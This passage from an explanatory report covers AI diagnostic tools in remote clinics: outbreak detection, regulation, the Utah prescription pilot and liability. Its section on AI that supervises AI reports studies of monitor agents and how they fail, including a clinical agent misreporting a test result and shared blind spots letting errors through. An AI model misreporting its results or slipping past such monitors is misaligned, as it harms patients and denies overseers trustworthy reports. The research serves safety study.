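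A named person at the service should be able to stop the software without asking the vendor, and the nurse should know how to reach that person at any hour. The same person has to decide what happens to patients the software cleared while it was faulty. Fixing a scratched camera lens doesn't correct the results of patients already photographed through it, so the service must work out when the fault began and call those patients back.

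### When odd cases cluster

*TRIAGE* lists emerging diseases among the changes that can make a model less accurate. The change may also be the first sign of the disease. In another invented example, the software in a network of 20 clinics abstains on about two skin cases per clinic each week. One week it abstains on nine at a single clinic.

A week like that would happen by chance somewhere in the network about once in four years, so someone should look into it. An alarm at six cases would catch a smaller outbreak, but it would also go off by chance about 17 times a year. The network could use both thresholds, with a phone call to the nurse at six cases and a full investigation at nine.

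The investigator should first rule out a new camera, a new operator or a software update, all more common than a new disease. Then she should compare the nine cases. If the rashes look alike and the patients share a household, a workplace or a well, an infection or a poison becomes much more likely.

The model may not abstain on any case in an outbreak. If it labels the new infection "eczema, 94%", the first sign will be a sudden rise in eczema diagnoses, followed by return visits from patients whose cream hasn't worked. A service should therefore track the number of each common diagnosis, return visits and the nurse's comments. Researchers tested the detectors described earlier on stored images, not during real outbreaks, so tracking abstentions should supplement ordinary disease surveillance, not replace it.

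If the cluster has no technical explanation, several people need to know, roughly in this order:

1. **The nurse and the distant doctor**, on the same day, so that they can isolate patients who may be infectious and take samples.
2. **The district or national public health office**, without waiting for a diagnosis. It needs the number of cases, dates, places, ages, symptoms and pictures.
3. **The laboratory**, which has to know that the usual tests may not be enough.
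4. **The other clinics in the network**, which may have seen one or two similar cases and thought nothing of them.
5. **The vendor**, which may have customers elsewhere with the same pattern and should not keep giving confident answers about a disease its model doesn't know.

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. A software company's weekly report does not replace this notification.

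### AI that supervises AI

Re-reading takes specialists' time, and the US government is funding an attempt to automate part of it. In September 2026 ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, announced six teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme to build AI that looks after people with heart failure between clinic visits. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, will each build a clinical agent, meaning AI that talks to patients and can carry out some care itself. Stanford University will build a supervisory agent to monitor the clinical agents. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will try out the agents, and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory will evaluate them independently.

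Under the programme's call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the supervisor should read what the patient tells the clinical agent and what the agent proposes, and estimate how risky, urgent and uncertain the case is. It should then let the action go ahead or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisor should trigger a "hard-stop analysis" and put the agent into a safe mode. The stated aim is to remove the need for clinicians to approve AI output before anyone acts on it.

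According to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*, Stanford plans to check recommendations in three stages: a filter for outliers, a set of rules, and an AI auditor that researches the case in depth and explains its decision. The filter might catch a dose ten times larger than usual. A rule might block a drug that raises potassium if the patient's potassium is already high. The auditor would need to catch advice that looks normal and breaks no rule but is wrong for the patient.

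All of this is still planned. The three companies have 24 months to submit their agents to the FDA. Kaiser intends to run the agents silently before randomised trials, and Atman plans a silent study at one centre, as Hodson (2026) reports in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, the programme's manager, Haider Warraich, calls the supervisor the harder half of the project.

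ARPA-H's targets for the end of the second year are that fewer than 3% of the clinical agent's results contain a serious error and that the supervisor correctly assesses the agent's accuracy more than 95% of the time. Suppose that the agent just misses its target, with serious errors in 3% of 10,000 actions, and that the supervisor catches 95% of errors and wrongly stops 5% of sound actions. The supervisor would catch 285 of the 300 errors and miss 15. It would also stop 485 sound actions, so clinicians would review 770 cases instead of 10,000.

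The closest evidence so far comes from a simulation. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) took correct records of AI agents working with patient files and put one error into each copy, such as a wrong dose or a skipped blood test. Six language models then judged 416 faulty versions and the correct originals. Given only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left that answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct versions. When they were also given the agent's actions and the patient data, the share of faulty versions they flagged was about 75 percentage points higher than the share of correct ones. Adding a rule-based program that could check the full patient record raised detection to 97%.

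Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting that the agent had misreported a test result, which suggests that a supervisor should check the data before it reads the explanation. The one judge with medical training did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only one to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

Only 12 of the errors in Ghafouri's study belonged to the most harmful category. The errors were also artificial, so the judges were less likely to make the same ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons as the first.

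Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company were more alike, as were accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. Checking a model with a different kind of AI may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

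None of these comparisons tested the supervision of patient care, but a blind spot shared by both AIs would be dangerous there. Suppose that 60 of the 300 serious errors in the ADVOCATE example come from such a blind spot, such as a disease missing from both AIs' training data. If the supervisor misses all 60 and catches 95% of the other 240, 72 errors get through instead of 15.

ARPA-H requires the teams to train the supervisor separately from the clinical agents, partly to prevent it from just agreeing with them. That should help but may not be enough, because the supervisor and the agents will learn from the same health systems' records, and both will start from existing models, since the programme excludes building a large model from scratch. Written rules are a more independent check, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

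The supervisor has the same problem it is meant to solve, because nobody checks the actions it approves. A service would still need clinicians to review a random sample of those actions, with some errors planted among them. When choosing between supervisors, the service should count the errors each one shares with the clinical agent, because the supervisor with the better average score may miss the same patients as the agent.

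## How much oversight is required, and who answers for errors?

Checking an AI's work takes a clinician's time, and remote clinics use AI because they have too few clinicians. Some people conclude that light supervision is acceptable there, since the alternative is often no specialist at all. Others fear that isolated patients will get a permanently lower standard of care, and that governments will treat the software as a reason to stop paying for human services.

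### Some care or none

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people live in a district and 100 of them have the same disease. An AI tests everyone and detects 90% of the sick, and half of those get treatment, so it helps 45 people. A visiting specialist detects 95% and treats everyone she diagnoses, but only 30% of the population ever sees her, so she helps 28 or 29. In general,

$$\text{people helped} = \text{sick people} \times \text{share tested} \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{share treated}$$

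The AI is less accurate but helps far more people because it reaches them. This holds as long as more than about 32% of the patients it detects get treatment. That seems achievable, since about half of the flagged patients who heard their result immediately in the Rwandan eye-screening trial went to their appointment.

But the comparison leaves out false alarms. If the AI also flags 10% of the 900 healthy people, and half of everyone it flags travels to the hospital, 45 sick people arrive along with 45 healthy ones. A hospital with 60 appointments and no way to tell them apart would treat only about 30 of the sick.

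It also leaves out other diseases. Suppose another 50 people have a serious condition that the AI doesn't test for. The specialist would see 15 of them and might notice the condition in 12, which would raise her total to about 40.

Access to the specialist can also change. A second doctor, a bus service or a telepresence link might let half the population see a specialist, and human care would then help more people than the AI.

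| Arrangement | Sick people helped, out of the original 100 |
|---|---|
| Specialist sees 30% of people | 28.5 |
| AI tests everyone | 45 |
| AI tests everyone, but the hospital has only 60 appointments | 30 |
| Specialist sees 50% of people | 47.5 |
| Specialist sees 30% of people and AI tests the other 70% | 60 |

If the specialist keeps visiting and the AI tests only the people she can't reach, 60 people get help. If the health ministry cancels her visits because the district now has AI, the number falls to 45. The ministry could still report a success, because 45 is well above the 28.5 before AI, but 15 people would miss treatment they could have had.

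Patients' consent is also weaker evidence in a village than in a city. A city patient who distrusts the software can ask for a doctor. If a village clinic offers nothing else, refusing the software means refusing care, so a patient's agreement there doesn't show that she finds the standard acceptable. Light supervision is easier to defend when the AI adds to existing care, the clinic measures the results, and someone reviews the arrangement whenever more staff become available.

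### Fifty billion dollars for rural America

In the United States, this argument is playing out over the Rural Health Transformation Program, a five-year, $50 billion federal fund. Congress created it in 2025 to soften the effects of a law expected to cut Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, by more than $900 billion over a decade, according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*. Many states plan to spend part of their share on AI.

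Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care". Mehmet Oz, who runs the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has called AI avatars the best way to help some communities. In NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care*, he suggests that robots could perform ultrasounds on pregnant women and report whether the baby is healthy without anyone looking at the image. CMS told NPR that Oz meant tools that extend the reach of licensed clinicians and are used under clinical oversight.

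The ultrasound proposal would remove the person best placed to notice a bad scan. In the thyroid experiment described earlier, the model's accuracy depended heavily on who held the probe. A robot might hold it more consistently, but somebody would have to show that first. A distant doctor who receives a result without an image also has no way to check it.

Carrie Henning-Smith, who helps run a rural health research centre at the University of Minnesota, told NPR that she doesn't want rural people "treated as guinea pigs". She expects a two-tier system, with human clinicians for people who have resources and avatars for everyone else. She adds that a nurse's salary stays in the town, while a software fee goes to Silicon Valley. That matters in places already losing services. More than 190 rural hospitals, about a tenth of the total, closed between 2005 and early 2024.

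Clinicians and managers in rural areas are more interested in help with paperwork. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital and clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, told KFF Health News that software that writes up appointments has reduced burnout. But he doubts that AI can save enough money to keep a failing hospital open. Six residents of Hot Springs, South Dakota, said the biggest problem with rural care was its cost or the long waits caused by staff shortages. One of them, Tara Haffner, accepted AI for some purposes but not for her own care. Another, Doug Nikkila, wanted it to remind nursing-home staff when residents needed attention. None of the six named a lack of diagnostic software as their main complaint, though so small a group can't represent rural America.

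There is little evidence to settle the argument. KFF Health News cites a paper that found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural healthcare from 2010 to April 2025, few of which examined outcomes or how clinics introduced the software. The new spending may not produce much more evidence, because CMS has no reporting requirements specific to AI and many states' applications mention tracking only how widely organisations adopt it. Vermont's funding terms for note-writing software include reporting how many clinicians and patients it serves, but not how much time it saves. Connecticut will at least track how often patient monitors raise accurate alerts.

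Adoption figures can't show whether AI has helped. In the invented district, the AI tests everyone, whether the hospital can treat 45 of the sick or only 30. A state would learn more by counting how many patients get treated and how many appointments with human clinicians are lost after the software is introduced.

### When American law treats software as a device

Software that diagnoses disease is usually a medical device in the United States, and its maker needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians, if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and the training organisation CITI Program explain them between them:

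- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's data or trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't drive it.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation herself, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads retinal photographs is a device because it fails the first criterion. A chatbot that diagnoses patients directly is generally one too, because the exemption covers only support for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the agency's existing device policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. A tool that comments on a clinician's written notes, as AI Consult does in Kenya, could qualify for the exemption if a company sold it in the United States.

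The last criterion does not suit a remote clinic well. It concerns what the software is designed to let a professional do, but a nurse there may be unable to judge the software's reasons, however clearly it displays them. She then relies mainly on its recommendation, which is the situation the criterion is meant to exclude.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now reach the market without FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA didn't ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Critics of the previous version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote into the law. Exempting more software may bring useful tools to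 clinics sooner, but clinics then have to check their accuracy themselves.

Software that does need FDA authorisation may change after receiving it. A significant change ordinarily requires a new application, but the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one and what harm they could do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. This suits AI that its maker retrains every few months, but it doesn't replace a clinic's own checks on each update.

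### Licences for doctors, and perhaps for software

Doctors need a licence even when regulators have approved the device they use. In the United States, the licence generally has to come from the state where the patient is, even if the doctor never leaves her own office. An interstate compact speeds up applications for doctors who qualify, but they still need a licence from each state where they treat patients. *Legal and regulatory pathways for telehealth and artificial intelligence* (Lamem, Alif and colleagues, 2026) finds that restrictive licensing often limits telehealth across regions, which hurts rural patients most because they have the fewest specialists nearby.

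Licensing rules exist so that patients have a board that can investigate a complaint and stop a dangerous doctor from practising. A service that uses radiologists from several continents has to work out which board that would be. One common solution is for the distant doctor to advise a local clinician, who remains responsible for the patient. But if that clinician is a nurse with no specialist training, the nurse becomes responsible for advice they can't fully assess.

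Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* points out that most state laws on medical practice assume that prescribers are human. Some states have passed laws to keep licences limited to humans. But lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for licensing AI. Device review works for a tool with one narrow task, such as reading a particular kind of scan, but a language model that interprets test results, adjusts doses and counsels patients works more like a clinician. Licensing would combine an entry standard with continuing supervision. It would also have to test for problems that an ordinary medical exam misses, such as invented facts,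 a tendency to agree with the patient and answers that vary unpredictably. Bressman compares today's AI market with American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how much the quality of medical schools varied.

A doctor's licence covers one person, while a licence for diagnostic software would cover every copy, so an update that introduced an error would affect all the software's patients at once. The licence would therefore have to apply to a particular version. The licensing examination would also need to include diseases absent from the training data.

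### What European law and the WHO ask for

The EU has written human oversight into law. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the relevant part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. Makers have to build these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
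- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or something similar

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Article 14 therefore doesn't require a doctor to check every diagnosis. It requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, with exceptions for areas such as policing, but sets no such rule for medicine. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses the problem of the nurse who can see a mistake but isn't allowed to act on it.

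It is less clear that the maker's duties would prevent many errors, since wrong advice misled even the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial. A stop button does not help an overseer who believes a wrong diagnosis such as "eczema, 94%".

The EU AI Act's human oversight rules, set out in Article 14, don't bind medical devices yet. After the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under the laws listed in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original Act listed the EU's medical device laws in Annex I, so the August 2028 date would cover most diagnostic software if the amendments left those laws there. It listed emergency triage systems in Annex III, which has the earlier date. Until then, makers still have to meet the EU's ordinary device rules.

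American and EU laws don't protect a patient in Malawi unless her own government adopts similar laws. WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health is meant for every country but isn't binding. It recommends that people stay in control of medical decisions and proposes a "human warranty", in which professionals, patients and designers agree on the points where a person must supervise the algorithm. A village clinic could use that approach to decide, for example, that a doctor reads every case the system abstains on, every urgent case and a random sample of the people it clears.

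None of these rules specifies how many cases a doctor should read. In Utah, a contract between Doctronic and a state office sets that number and so, in practice, the level of supervision.

### The legal gap in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic under which the state promises not to enforce some of its rules for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The state did not license the company's software. It won't pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription, and the software doesn't have to keep a medical record and give it to the patient, as a telehealth provider normally must. The state also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if the clinician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

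The state justifies the pilot as a way to improve access to care. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, reports that 24 of Utah's 29 counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that some counties have none. The agreement doesn't specifically require the company to report how many of its users live in those places, so the state could finish the pilot without learning whether it helped people there.

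The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians later urged the board to press for strong safeguards, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the call for suspension.

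The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials say that several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor still approves every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. They also object that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter outside a public meeting. ABC News reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the program.

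The doctor's approval is the state's strongest point, but that approval ends after the first phase. The board compares the AI with a careful doctor, but according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's list of questions could be an improvement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from their usual doctor. It weighs the benefits against how little information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions. Even so, access would let the reviewers check what the AI collected.

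Utah can waive only its own laws. The agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits it needs. Bressman argues that the software meets the FDA's definition of a device, and he notes that the agency hasn't authorised any generative AI model. Doctronic and the state reply that prescribing is part of medical practice, which states regulate. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relays from Politico that the FDA declined to comment on the pilot in January, saying the issue lay outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, formerly the agency's chief counsel, thought it might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or act later. As of July, Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

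Bressman seems right that the law is at least unsettled. A bill in Congress would allow AI to prescribe with a state's approval, and its sponsors would have less reason to propose it if the law already clearly allowed this. Patients are in an awkward position because the state has stopped enforcing its rules and the FDA hasn't said whether it will enforce its own.

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, is more sympathetic to the pilot. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) says it deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because many patients struggle to see a doctor for a renewal and doctors are usually not paid for handling requests by email. She is concerned about the lack of evidence and accountability, and about the loss of renewal visits, which doctors use to check for other problems. The agreement partly addresses the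 last concern by limiting how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, and the state has since begun the kind of independent review that Mello found missing.

She also warns about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a product after adoption with less scrutiny than it first faced, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah's wider experiment has grown, but through separate approvals. In April the state approved a Legion Health pilot for psychiatric drug renewals, with tighter safeguards than Doctronic's, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. In October it let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

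Acne is a mild condition, but a first prescription requires a diagnosis, so the service has to distinguish acne from rashes that look like it.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose a village clinic's software labels an infection as eczema with 94% confidence. A remote doctor approves the diagnosis, the nurse gives the patient a steroid cream, and the patient ends up in hospital. At least four parties could be responsible.

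| | What they controlled | Why holding them liable might be unfair or useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker** | Training data, testing, updates and warnings | The clinic may have used the software on patients it wasn't meant for |
| **Distant doctor** | Her review of the case | She saw only the file, perhaps for a few minutes |
| **Nurse** | The photograph, the examination and the decision to call for help | She couldn't check the diagnosis and may have had no authority to reject it |
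| **Clinic or health ministry** | The choice of software, the threshold, staffing and monitoring | It may have no money to pay, or may stop offering the service |

The maker is the strongest candidate to answer first for software errors, because it alone can correct the fault for every clinic at once. The company behind IDx-DR accepts liability by contract for the system's diagnostic errors. Hanhart and colleagues call this innovative but exceptional, since most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with physicians. They describe the usual arrangement as a "liability sink", in which professionals answer for AI decisions they could barely influence, while developers and institutions keep the savings.

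If a contract says that a doctor must approve every case, the AI's maker can argue that each error was hers. A doctor who approves 36 files a day would then carry the legal risk for all of them, even if she has no realistic chance of catching most mistakes. A service that asks her to supervise should therefore cover her in its insurance and limit her responsibility to what a competent reviewer could have found with the same time and information.

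Utah's agreement removes one part of that burden by protecting the named prescriber from state discipline, provided the company keeps to the agreement. Since the AI has no licence to lose, neither it nor the doctor then faces the usual professional penalties for a bad renewal. The state can end the pilot, and the agreement expressly preserves an injured patient's legal remedies, including the right to sue. It also requires the company to protect the two state agencies involved from any claims.

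How much that right is worth depends on the courts. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Yet the company also has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. An insurer normally pays only when its customer is legally responsible, so the policy doesn't settle whether the disclaimer would hold up in court. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether a company in this position is as responsible as a prescribing doctor would be, mostly because the question hasn't been brought to them. A patient who sues will need evidence, which the waived duty to keep a medical record could make harder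 to get. Doctronic has promised to log each decision the AI makes, but the company holds the log.

European patients may find it easier to get compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to take effect in December 2026, treats software as a product. Patients harmed by a defective system won't have to prove that the maker was careless, though they will generally have to show that the system was defective and that the defect harmed them.

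That leaves out patients whom the software misdiagnoses even when it works as specified. A test with 90% sensitivity misses one sick person in ten, and its maker states this in the instructions. If the nurse used the test correctly and the clinic monitored it properly, nobody did anything wrong, but some of the people it missed may go blind.

WHO's guidance raises the option of a no-fault fund, which could pay those patients without a lawsuit. Suppose a service screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have the disease, and the software misses 50. If 10 of those 50 suffer lasting harm before their next test and the fund pays each of them $5,000, it needs $50,000, or $5 per person screened. The payments might be too small to make up for lost sight. Somebody also has to find the missed patients before the fund can pay them, so a service that never re-examines the people it clears would have very few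 claims.
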